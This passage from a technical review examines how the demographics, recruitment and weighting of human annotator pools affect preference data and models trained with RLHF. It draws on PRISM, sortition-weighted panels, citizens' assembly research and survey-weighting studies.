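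When Lerner and colleagues tested all the classifiers on answers from the whole pool, accuracy differed significantly depending on the sex, race and age of the annotators whose answers had trained them. But accuracy can differ because one group's answers were fewer or noisier, even if both classifiers were learning the same standard of fairness.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) describes a Llama model that predicts offensiveness ratings from annotators' demographics. Its training data left out several groups, including Brazilians and people over 50. The model chose the right label more often for these groups than for those in its training data, at both the individual and group level. But its predicted probabilities matched the actual ratings less closely for the missing groups. This would matter in a reward model, which is fitted to the share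 of annotators who make each judgement.

Adding members of a group to an annotator pool gives that group more influence over the scores, but if its members often disagree, the model may still predict their judgements poorly. A developer who wants to know how well a model serves a group therefore has to test it on that group's judgements rather than rely on the group's share of the pool. How the groups' judgements are combined also matters, since a majority vote among Lerner and colleagues' group models predicted the judgements of eight of the nine groups better than the single model trained on everyone.

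### Can opinions pass through neutral conversations?

In all these experiments, the researchers tested models on the same kind of content that the annotators had judged. The online post *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback* describes a small Stanford experiment that looked for effects on unrelated topics. If people's choices between everyday answers reflected their wider outlook, the make-up of an annotator pool could influence a model's politics even when the training data contained nothing political.

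The idea came from an Anthropic study of "subliminal learning", in which a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Anthropic also found that these preferences did not reliably pass between models built on different base models. Human annotators share no base model with the model they train, so the same mechanism is less likely in their case.

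The Stanford researchers took PRISM conversations without political or value-laden topics and selected about 600 preference pairs each from annotators in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on each country's pairs. They then compared the copies' answers to 2,556 international survey questions with the answers people in each country had given.

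No copy showed a reliable advantage on its own country's opinions. All four copies were closer to American and British opinion (a similarity of about 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match) than to Chilean or Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72), probably because of what the model had learned before the experiment.

The American and British copies differed a little in style. The American one used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British one used more question marks. These three features stood out among the 22 measured, and about one would be expected to do so by chance. A classifier identified which copy had written a text 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Since there was only one copy per country, the differences could also come from ordinary variation between training runs.

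The post describes the work as "purely preliminary and exploratory", and finding no effect on opinions is weak evidence that none exists. Six hundred pairs may be too few to shift a model's existing opinions, and a larger model might learn patterns that this one did not. Still, the result is unsurprising, because two answers about booking a hotel room seldom differ on anything that Chileans and Britons disagree about politically.

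## What changes when the pool is rebalanced to match a population?

Rebalancing a pool is a milder change than training on one group alone. Measuring its effect requires preference data that identify each annotator and list their characteristics. Few public datasets include this information, so most of the evidence comes from one, PRISM.

### The people in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries through Prolific in late 2023. Participants first answered questions about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, marital status, employment, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence, but not about their politics. Most then held six conversations with chatbots: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in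 their community or country.

In the first turn of a conversation, up to four of 21 language models answered the participant's prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Only the best-rated model continued, giving two answers per turn. Those two answers were more alike in style and content than answers from different models, and their ratings were closer together. Rebalancing the pool can therefore do less with the ratings from later turns.

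Prolific could match samples to census data only in the United States and Britain, and only on age, ethnicity and gender. Kirk and colleagues later found some discrepancies with recent census figures even on those variables, and could only partly correct them. Elsewhere, they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to recruit a similar number of people from each region, and balanced men and women where possible. The full pool still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

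PRISM's "representative" American sample was designed to match the population on only three variables. Recruitment did not ensure that its shares of graduates, churchgoers or Republicans resembled the country's.

### People bring their own topics

Participants chose their own topics, and the choices differed somewhat between groups. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics (30% of prompts fitted none of them) and tested whether gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion predicted which topics people raised. About 11% of the coefficients were significant at a threshold where chance would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people talked about elections and travel more than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

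The groups still overlapped a great deal. In 84% of small clusters of similar prompts, the writers were at least as diverse as random sampling would produce. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People's ratings also differed within such clusters, so the choice of topic doesn't explain all the disagreement between participants.

Rebalancing the pool is more complicated when people choose their own topics, because a person's weight applies to everything they talked about. Suppose 80% of a pool is under 45, compared with half of the target population. Suppose also that everyone contributes the same number of judgements, and that 5% of younger people's prompts and 15% of older people's are about elections.

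| | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Older people's share of all judgements | 20% | 50% |
| Elections' share of all judgements | 7% | 10% |
| Older people's share of judgements about elections | 43% | 75% |
| Older people's share of judgements about everything else | 18% | 47% |

On most topics, the weights bring older people's share of the data close to half, their share of the population. On elections, their share was already close to half, and the weights raise it well above that. There is also more election data in total, so election prompts have more influence on the reward model.

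Whether 75% is too much depends on whom the data should represent. If half of a product's users are over 45 and users choose topics as the annotators did, older users will ask three quarters of the questions about elections, and the weighted data match that share. If the developer wants answers about elections to suit the adult population, older people should supply half of those judgements, and the weights have to differ by topic.

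The problem disappears when everyone judges the same prompts. Part of Community Alignment, the dataset from Zhang and colleagues, comes close to this. Elsewhere in the dataset, annotators wrote their own prompts, following instructions that used PRISM's wording to steer them towards their values.

### Which model wins, and for whom?

Kirk and colleagues then used the ratings to rank the 21 models, mainly by how often each beat the others. They used only the opening turns from participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. The ranking depended on where people lived. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, one of Meta's Llama models was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well when people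 raised controversial subjects and badly when they could talk about anything, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

Part of this variation is noise. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random from the same pool, the results varied so much that the top ten models were hard to separate. In a regional sample of similar size, a model could easily move several places by chance.

Their third case study is closer to the decision a developer faces. A hypothetical small group picks the model it rates highest on average, and everybody gets that model. The researchers drew many such groups from the American and British samples and recorded how well each group's choice suited the rest of the population. Some groups were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

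Larger random groups picked better models than smaller ones. Groups of American men picked models that suited the American sample less well than those picked by mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 White Americans picked models that suited the whole American sample slightly better than those picked by representative groups, but suited non-White participants worse. One possible reason for the better overall fit is that White participants were the majority and agreed more with each other, so their choices varied less from draw to draw.

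No model suited most people. The best one for Americans had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four answers in an opening turn, compared with 25% for a model no better than the rest. These groups chose among finished models, so the case study shows that the choice of people affects which model is selected, but not how much of the effect would remain after training. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which combines PRISM with simulated annotators, reports that both a jury's make-up and its voting rule can substantially change the outcome, particularly when the jurors' preferences vary widely.

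### A lottery for annotators

Sana and colleagues then trained models on a rebalanced PRISM pool. They set quotas to match American adults on seven variables, none of them political: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, marital status and employment status. The target shares for religion came from Pew, and the rest came from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

The quotas applied to each variable separately, as in raking. A group's share of the panel could differ from its share of the population by up to a tenth of that share, so a group that makes up half of American adults could be 45% to 55% of the panel. With that tolerance, the largest panel that could be drawn from PRISM's 1,394 usable annotators had 145 people.

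Many panels of 145 people would satisfy the quotas. LEXIMIN, an algorithm that organisers of citizens' assemblies use, assigns each possible panel a probability of selection. It maximises the chance of the person least likely to serve, then that of the next least likely person, and so on. Two people alike on all seven variables get the same chance.

Suppose a lottery draws panels of four from a pool of eight graduates and two non-graduates, and each panel must contain two people from each group. Both non-graduates serve on every panel, while each graduate serves on a quarter of them. If each person's weight is their chance of serving, a non-graduate counts four times as much as a graduate, which is the same ratio that poststratification to a population that is half graduates would give.

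Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. In the "Hard Panel" version they drew one panel and trained only on its members' judgements. In the "Soft Panel" version they kept everyone and weighted each annotator by their chance of selection, π. The two are related by a simple identity. If Lᵢ is the average loss on annotator i's comparisons, then across all the panels the lottery might draw,

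average panel loss = (1/145) × Σᵢ πᵢLᵢ

This holds because annotator i contributes Lᵢ/145 to the loss of each panel they sit on, and they sit on a fraction πᵢ of the panels. The right-hand side is the loss in the Soft Panel version. Since every panel meets the quotas, the weighted pool meets them too.

### How the models compared

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on four versions of the data, including PRISM's own American sample, and compared the results with the original model. They judged the models against a constitution, a written list of principles for a chatbot's behaviour, with 75 clauses drawn from an earlier exercise with about a thousand Americans. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in total. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question from best to worst, five times, with the answers in random order.

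The table's last column gives the average number of rival answers, out of four, that each model's answer beat. Five equally good models would each score 2.

| Training data | Annotators | Preference pairs | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel matched on seven variables | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Full pool, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
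| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

In direct comparison, the panel's model beat the full pool's model 61.8% of the time and the American sample's model 57.6% of the time. The weighted pool's model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.6% to 53.4%. Five other ways of combining the rankings gave results in the same direction, and models with 1 and 3 billion parameters ranked in the same order.

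The model trained on the weighted full pool won two more comparisons per hundred than an even split would give. Training on the unweighted pool raised the score by 0.44 over no preference training, and weighting added another 0.08. The panel's advantage over the full pool was much larger, at 0.53.

A later version of the study, retitled *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, adds tests of panel size, other weighting functions and a second preference dataset. The panel still gave the best result on PRISM. Weighting everyone was more competitive on data where selecting a panel meant discarding much better judgements, and the paper now calls the benefit "dataset-dependent". A developer who discards most of a pool to balance it can evidently lose as much from lower-quality judgements as they gain from the balance.

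### Did demographic balance produce the gain?

The panel and the weighted pool match American adults on the same seven variables, to within the same tolerance, yet the weighted pool had only about a seventh of the panel's success (0.08 against 0.53). Something besides the panel's demographic quotas must therefore account for most of its lead.

One possible explanation is chance in who was on the panel. The February version trained on a single panel of 145 people, and its confidence intervals come from resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, so they don't show how the result might change with a different panel. Kirk and colleagues had already found that samples of 100 from this pool disagree noticeably about which models are best. Repeating the experiment with smaller models does little to rule out chance, because the same panel appears to have supplied the data each time.

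Repetition is another possible explanation. Every model had the same number of training steps, so training repeated the smaller datasets more often. By a rough calculation, it used each of the panel's pairs about 20 times, compared with twice for the full pool. Both small datasets beat both large ones, which is consistent with the idea that repeated training on fewer people's judgements helped. Sana and colleagues noticed that the small datasets had moved the models further from their starting point, and they retrained with fewer steps to even this out. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little, but the shorter run still used each of the panel's pairs about 12 times.

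None of the five models in the comparison was trained on data from 145 people drawn at random, without quotas. Including such a model would have separated the effect of balance from the effect of a small dataset.

The comparison between the weighted and unweighted pools doesn't have this problem, because both used all the data. But it changes two things at once. Sana and colleagues gave every annotator equal influence before applying the demographic weights. They describe no such step for the unweighted pool, where prolific annotators counted for more. Some of the two-point advantage could therefore come from giving annotators equal influence rather than from matching the census. Training on the full pool with equal influence per annotator and no demographic weights would test this.

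The panel was also mostly non-American, with 56 of its 145 members from PRISM's American study, 27 from Britain, and the rest from elsewhere. A Catholic in Mexico could fill a place meant for a Catholic in Ohio. Sana and colleagues accepted this because PRISM had too few Americans to fill a panel, but it means the panel wasn't matched on country even though it was meant to represent one. The effect on the result is unclear. The panel beat the American sample on an American benchmark, so either nationality hardly matters for that benchmark or other differences outweighed it.

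Sana and colleagues suggest two reasons why the panel did better than the American sample. The lottery gives people with rare characteristics a reasonable chance of serving, and it treats demographically identical people alike. But the weights also have both properties, and the weighted pool scored below the American sample.

### Where the yardstick came from

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the 75 clauses came about. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, wanted members of the public to write a chatbot's principles. In their method, a model replaces many human judgements by comparing answers against a constitution, so the public influences training through the principles instead of through preference pairs.

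The 1,002 participants matched American adults on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, which the survey company could not provide. Of these four variables, only age and gender are among Sana and colleagues' seven quotas. The study therefore trains on one sample and grades the result by the principles of a sample matched on a different set of variables.

Participants also had to pass a screening test. They selected the topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and the topics they had read news articles about in the past four months. Only people who selected generative AI both times could take part. Huang and colleagues added this filter because pilot runs without it had attracted a lot of spam. They did not expect it to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023.

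That comparison is too generous, because having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker criterion than having recently both read about generative AI and talked about it. The sample probably has too many people who follow technology news, and matching on age, gender, income and geography cannot correct for that. The constitution's sampling left out interest in AI, which plausibly affects what people want from a chatbot.

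The way the researchers selected the clauses matters even more for the sortition study. Participants voted on one another's suggestions on Polis, an online platform for large-scale deliberation. An algorithm then sorted the voters into two groups by their voting patterns, the larger almost twice the size of the smaller. Each statement's score was the product of the two groups' rates of agreement:

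score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

If 86% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.74. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group support another statement, it scores only 0.57, although about 83% of all participants agree with it. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first statement would enter the constitution.

This protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also fills the constitution with things that nearly everyone wants, such as answers that are truthful, respectful, easy to understand and free of bullying. A list of principles that Americans agree on makes the effect of weighting hard to detect, because a model could improve on most of them by writing clearer and more accurate answers.

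The measure can reflect some differences between people. Huang and colleagues point out that individuals may accept a principle and still disagree about how to apply it. For example, two people who both want balanced answers about immigration may disagree about which answers are balanced. In the sortition study, however, GPT-5.2 judged which answers were balanced, so the results depend on that model's interpretation of each clause rather than any American's.

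Results from two models that Huang and colleagues trained also suggest modest effects. One was trained on the public's constitution and the other on Anthropic's, with everything else kept the same. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The models did equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Neither model leaned more than the other toward any part of the American political spectrum. The experiment compares the public with a company, so it doesn't show what a sample matched on other variables would have written.

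### A simulation with the right variable

In the PRISM experiments, nobody knows how the whole population would have judged the answers. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* simulates the population instead. Eckman, Ma and four co-authors started with 3,000 tweets that real annotators had labelled as offensive or not. They invented two types of annotator, each making up half of the population. Type A is less likely than the real annotators to mark any given tweet as offensive, and type B is more likely to, by the same number of percentage points. The researchers varied this number from 5 to 30.

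They created four sets of labels for the same tweets. The last column of the table shows how far the share of "offensive" labels should fall below the population's when each type is 30 points from the average. The estimate does not account for tweets so mild or so nasty that the share would go below 0% or above 100%.

| Labels per tweet | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|
| 6 from type A, 6 from type B | 0 points |
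| 6 from type A, 3 from type B | 10 points |
| 9 from type A, 3 from type B | 15 points |
| 6 from type A, 3 from type B counted twice | 0 points |

The researchers trained classifiers on each set, using RoBERTa, an older language model from Meta. With the unbalanced labels, the classifiers' predicted probabilities differed from the actual share of people who found a tweet offensive, and the gap grew as the two types became more different. The copied labels, which counted three people twice instead of using six different people, gave predictions about as good as the balanced labels did.

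Ordinary accuracy scores, which count only whether the yes-or-no label is right, hardly differed among the four sets. A developer who monitored accuracy alone would have missed the imbalance. Tests that count how often a reward model picks the preferred answer may also fail to reveal this kind of imbalance.

The results were less clear for hate speech. Few of the tweets counted as hate speech, and copying the labels gave no improvement over the whole test set, though it did seem to help on tweets where 40% to 60% of the original annotators had seen hate speech. The researchers generated each set of labels only once, so some of the instability in the results may be due to chance.

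The simulation shows that weighting works when the designer has recorded the characteristic that causes the disagreement. This result was almost guaranteed, because annotator type was the only thing that made the labels differ, and the researchers knew every annotator's type and each type's exact share of the population. If they had known only the annotators' ages, and both types had been equally common at every age, weighting by age would have left the 10-point shortfall unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that in real projects it is hard to know which characteristics affect the labels and to find population figures for them.

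### Has anyone varied only the variables?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested the choice of stratification variables. Such a test would weight the same annotators' judgements to the same population twice, using a different list of variables each time, then train a model on each weighted version and compare the models.

The study's closest test of the choice of variables compares a model trained on data from Sana and colleagues' panel, matched on seven variables, with one trained on PRISM's American sample, matched on three. The panel's model won 57.6% of the time. But the two groups also differed in size, in the countries their members came from, in how often training repeated each pair and probably in how much prolific annotators counted. The model trained on the weighted pool, matched on the same seven variables as the panel, scored lower than the three-variable sample's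 model. Matching on more variables therefore went with a better model in one comparison and a worse one in the other, and neither isolates the effect of the variables.

Survey researchers have tested how the choice of weighting variables affects survey estimates, as in Pew's comparison. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a Korean simulation of election polls from 2014, in which adjusting for region, sex and age group barely reduced the systematic bias. The reduction depended on how well the weighting variables explained the vote. Preference data probably behaves similarly, but nobody has measured how much the choice of weighting variables affects a trained model.

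PRISM could support part of the experiment, though weighting on politics would require a different dataset. A researcher could rake the full pool to the American population on age, gender and ethnicity, then rake it again with education and religion added. Both versions would use all the pairs and give each person equal weight before raking. Repeating the training on resampled sets of annotators would show whether the two models differ more than models trained on different samples of people do. The test questions would need to cover topics on which the groups disagree, and people from those groups would be better judges of the answers than GPT-5.2.

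Some of the work can be done without training a model. Where many annotators have judged the same two answers, as in part of Community Alignment, anyone who has the annotators' relevant characteristics on record can compute the weighted share that prefers each answer under both lists. If an answer's share is nearly the same under both lists on almost every prompt, the choice of list can hardly matter for those prompts. If the majority prefers a different answer under each list on some prompts, those are the prompts on which to compare trained models.

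Gordon and colleagues built a related check into their system of simulated juries, which searches for the smallest change in a jury's make-up that would reverse a classification. If changing one juror reverses the decision, it depends heavily on who is on the jury. A designer could look at such cases first when deciding whether another variable is worth recording.

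## What happens to a dimension that the design leaves out?

Every design leaves out most of the ways in which people differ. The harm this does depends mainly on how people get into the pool. A random sample of the whole population tends to roughly match the population even on the omitted dimensions, because everyone has the same chance of being selected. But annotators choose whether to sign up, so nothing keeps the pool representative on those dimensions.

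### When a lottery chooses the people

Research on citizens' assemblies provides the reassuring case. Organisers draw members by lot and often reserve seats for particular groups, for example half for women. In *No Stratification Without Representation*, Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019) studied how such strata affect a group that nobody has recorded, such as people who hold a certain opinion. If everyone has the same chance of selection, a group that makes up half of the population gets half of the seats on average, with or without strata. The strata can change only how much the group's share varies around that average.

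In one of their examples, a population of 500 women and 500 men sends 20 people to a panel. Half of the population holds the opinion: 90% of the women and 10% of the men. Without strata, the number of opinion-holders on the panel has a variance of

k × (m/n) × (1 − m/n) × (n − k)/(n − 1) = 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 980/999 ≈ 4.9

where n is the size of the population, m the number of opinion-holders and k the number of seats. If the organiser reserves ten seats for each sex, the same formula applies within each, and the two variances add up to about 1.8. The typical deviation from ten opinion-holders falls from 2.2 seats to 1.3. Stratifying by sex has made the representation of an opinion steadier, although nobody asked about it.

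Stratifying reduces the variance only if the opinion correlates with the strata. With two strata, and ignoring small corrections, it removes a share of the variance equal to the square of that correlation, here 0.8² = 64%. If half of the women and half of the men hold the opinion, the correlation is zero and stratifying doesn't help, but it raises the variance only from 4.90 to 4.91.

Benadè and colleagues prove that this holds for every possible hidden group:

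variance with strata ≤ (n − 1)/(n − k) × variance without strata

The factor is 1.02 in the small example and about 1.00003 for Ireland's 99-member Citizens' Assembly. The theorem requires each stratum to be large enough for at least one seat on average, and it requires careful rounding, because a stratum may be entitled to 3.4 seats. To round, the organiser lines up the population stratum by stratum, cuts the line into k equal blocks and fills one seat from each block. Where a block straddles two strata, a random draw decides which gets the seat. An irrelevant stratum does far less harm than an irrelevant weight, because everyone on the panel still counts equally.

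To test how much strata help with real attitudes, the researchers treated 1,714 respondents to the 2014 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, as one population and 1,956 respondents from 2016 as another, and drew panels of 50. One of the three researchers played the organiser. He could use 14 background characteristics, including party and religion, and five attitudes for each year. He had to choose his strata before learning how they performed on attitudes he had not seen.

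His strata made the representation of every hidden attitude steadier, often by as much as adding four seats to an unstratified panel would have. Simple strata by sex and race helped less, and they made the representation of one attitude slightly less steady. Strata that a computer built from the same 14 characteristics in random order typically improved precision by about as much as one extra seat would, and never reduced it by more than the equivalent of a third of a seat.

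The gain varied with the attitude. Ignoring rounding, the organiser's 2016 strata removed about 15% of the variance for views on reducing income inequality but only 4% for views on spending on parks. Knowing the topic in advance did not reliably help. When his colleagues revealed one hidden topic for each year, his revised strata did better on medical care and slightly worse on taxes.

Even a designer who knows people's party and religion thus controls only a small part of the variation in an unrecorded attitude. This would hardly matter if annotators were chosen by a true lottery, because a pool of annotators is much larger than a citizens' panel. If a developer drew 1,000 people at random and all of them agreed to take part, the share holding any given attitude would be within about three percentage points of the population's share 95% of the time.

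### When people decide for themselves

The theorem assumes that everyone the lottery picks will serve, and Benadè and colleagues leave open what to do about refusals. Yet typically only 2% to 5% of people invited to a citizens' panel are willing to take part, and some groups volunteer more than others, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020).

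Their remedy is to select each volunteer with a probability inversely proportional to that person's chance of volunteering. A volunteer who had a 1% chance of volunteering is then four times as likely to get a seat as one who had a 4% chance. This restores nearly equal chances for the whole population if those probabilities are known. Organisers cannot observe them, so the researchers estimate them by comparing the volunteers' recorded characteristics with a survey of the general population. Two people with the same recorded characteristics get the same estimate, even if one of them volunteered because of an attitude that the form doesn't ask about.

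Annotator pools start further back, since nobody sends invitations to a random sample in the first place. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error that results when a sample's average stands in for a population's:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers. The most important quantity, ρ, is the correlation across the population between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample (1 if so, 0 if not). The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however people got into the sample, as long as their recorded answers are accurate.

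Random sampling works because it keeps the correlation ρ tiny, around 1/√N for a population of N people. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes this as the formal sense in which a random design improves data quality. When people select themselves, nothing keeps ρ small, and the middle term magnifies whatever correlation there is.

Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for voting for Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 election. That is small, but its magnitude is about 70 times 1/√N, which is about 0.00007 for the American electorate. In a sample of 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, the middle term is about 10 and σ is about 0.5, so the error is roughly 2.5 percentage points, about what a random sample of only 400 people would give on average.

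An annotator pool is a far smaller fraction of its target population. For 1,000 people drawn from 250 million adults, the middle term is about 500, so a correlation of just 0.0006 shifts the result on a closely divided judgement by 15 points. The correlation, ρ, depends on the answers, so it differs for each question. The same pool can therefore be nearly perfect for comparing two summaries of a football match but badly skewed for comparing two answers about vaccines.

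### Weights on the wrong variables

In the weighted version of the identity, ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their weights (zero for anyone outside the sample), and the effective sample size replaces the actual sample size. Weighting reduces the error only if it shrinks ρ by more than it increases the middle term.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) applied this to three American surveys that asked people whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, using official vaccination counts as the true figure. The table gives each survey's error in mid-May 2021.

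| Survey | People per wave | Main weighting variables | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | Age, sex, state, education, race | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 | Age, gender, education, race, region, income; party in some waves | 4 points |

Education was one dimension that the Facebook survey left out of its weighting. People without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census Bureau's survey did weight on education and race, and its estimate of vaccination was almost as far off. Bradley and colleagues suspect political partisanship, which is related to both vaccination and survey response. Neither of the large surveys had asked about it, and the law bars American census agencies from asking. Living in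 a rural area may also have contributed.

To separate the effect of the weighting variables from that of recruitment, they reweighted a March wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey on age and gender alone. Its error rose from one point to two, while the Facebook survey, which was weighted on nearly the same variables, overestimated uptake by 11 points in the same period. Axios-Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from random addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access, so there was less for the weights to correct. How much an omitted variable matters therefore depends on recruitment as well as on the variable.

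### Trust in technology: two examples

An invented example shows how far weighting can correct for an omitted dimension. Suppose annotators choose between a confident and a cautious answer about a new medical app. Among people with high trust in technology, 80% prefer the confident answer, compared with 30% of people with low trust. Age affects this preference only through trust.

The target population is half young and half old. High trust is more common among the young (70%) than among older people (30%), so half of the population has it. The true share preferring the confident answer is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%.

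The developer's pool is 80% young. Its members all signed up for online work, so they trust technology more than other people their age. High trust is found in 85% of the young volunteers and 60% of the older ones. The developer has recorded age but not trust. The table shows the result, along with a variant in which 50% of the young volunteers and 80% of the older ones have high trust.

| | Volunteers more trusting at every age | Older volunteers very trusting, young ones wary |
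|---|---|---|
| High trust among young volunteers | 85% | 50% |
| High trust among older volunteers | 60% | 80% |
| Prefer the confident answer: raw pool | 70% | 58% |
| Prefer the confident answer: weighted by age | 66% | 62.5% |
| Prefer the confident answer: population | 55% | 55% |

Where volunteers are more trusting at every age, weighting helps a little. It corrects the surplus of young people, which accounts for about 4 of the 15 points of error. The surplus of trusting people within each age group remains:

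remaining error = (0.8 − 0.3) × [0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.30)] ≈ 0.11

The expression in square brackets is the average difference in trust between volunteers and other people of the same age. Age weights cannot reduce it, because they don't change the mix of people within an age group. In this example, the confident answer wins with or without the error, but if its true share had been 45%, an 11-point error would have changed which answer won.

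In the variant, weighting increases the error. The hypothetical pool is mostly young freelancers who worry that software will take their jobs, with a few older enthusiasts. The raw pool is only three points off, because the wary young volunteers partly offset the trusting older ones. Weighting by age raises the influence of the older volunteers, who are the least typical people in the pool, from 20% to 50%. The error grows to 7.5 points, even though the pool now matches the population on age.

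The developer recorded only age, so they can't tell whether weighting has helped or hurt. If they had also recorded trust and known that half the population has it, weighting by trust would have given 55% in both cases. Without that information, a sensitivity analysis can at least show how atypical the volunteers would have to be to change the outcome.

### What real pools leave out

Pew found that most of the bias in its volunteer samples remained after weighting on all nine of its variables. No comparable measurement exists for annotators. The evidence is scattered, comes mostly from workers on Prolific, and usually concerns who takes part rather than whether those people judge answers differently.

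Familiarity with AI is an obvious example of a dimension that a design can leave out. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) began with an American Prolific sample matched to the population on age, sex and ethnicity, but 85% of the participants had used ChatGPT and 93% had used some generative AI tool. The paper attributes this to both the study's title and the platform's tech-savvy workers. An advertisement for rating chatbot answers would probably attract the same sort of people.

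Attitudes to AI also affect who agrees to work alongside it. In *Hybrid Panels*, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) asked 1,201 Prolific members in Germany whether they would join a survey panel in which language models supplied some of the answers. About 69% said they probably would, compared with 83% for an ordinary panel. Those willing to join were more positive about AI than those who were not (3.63 against 3.13 on an attitude scale), further to the right politically and more often men. The two groups did not differ in education, so balancing such a panel by education would not correct its members' more positive attitudes to AI. These are stated intentions, and everyone in the study had already joined Prolific, so the actual gap between volunteers and the general population could be larger or smaller.

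Relevant knowledge can differ as well. *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) cites earlier research showing that Prolific workers' knowledge of security and privacy is not representative. This knowledge might affect which of two answers about sharing personal data they find more helpful.

No census measures workers' experience on a platform such as Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared survey participants with all active Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. Most demographic differences were modest, but people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were under-represented in all three countries.

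Some researchers exclude newcomers on purpose. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) accepted only people with at least 100 earlier submissions and an approval rate of at least 95%. Researchers use such rules to get careful work, and the rules don't necessarily bias preferences. But experienced workers may have learned what the people who pay them like to see, and the rule would then affect the training data.

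The omission is easier to criticise when the content is political. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six Prolific workers in Germany judged whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The researchers did not screen them for political orientation, which they list as a limitation because it may affect how people interpret such comments. Many datasets have the same gap. All four datasets that *Who and What?* analysed record age and gender, but only two record political views and only one records moral outlook.

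Religiosity divides annotators too. *Are we chasing ghosts?* found that two groups disagreed more the further apart they were, as with irreligious and very religious annotators. In two of its four datasets, where only about five people rated each comment, no way of grouping the raters explained all of the disagreement. The researchers suspect that those few raters didn't include the group that would explain the rest, though five ratings are too few to establish much about any one comment.

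Balancing a pool on one variable may correct only a small part of the imbalance in a related variable that the design leaves out. In *PluriHarms*, conservatives tended to be more religious, and political affiliation and the importance of religion had a correlation of −0.45, which is 0.20 when squared. If religious people were more likely to sign up because of their religiosity, and the relationships were roughly linear, balancing the pool by politics would correct about a fifth of the imbalance in religiosity. Gender and politics had a correlation of only 0.22, so under similar assumptions, balancing by gender would correct about 5% of a political imbalance.

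### The state a rater is in

Some influences on a judgement come from the annotator's current state rather than their lasting characteristics. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer different answers, such as ones that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. The supporting evidence is mainly about content moderators, who see violent and abusive material for much of the day, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

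In one of the paper's illustrations, 20% of the judgements come from people in a strained state, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose answer 1. This raises answer 1's share of all judgements from 50% to 53% and widens the gap between the two answers' scores by 0.12. Strong optimization toward those scores (β = 10) would then raise answer 1 from 50% of the model's outputs to 77%.

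Recruiting more annotators doesn't reduce this shift if the new ones work under the same conditions. Shared conditions can also make annotators' judgements more alike, so each judgement adds less information. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the pool is about as informative as 48 independent annotators.

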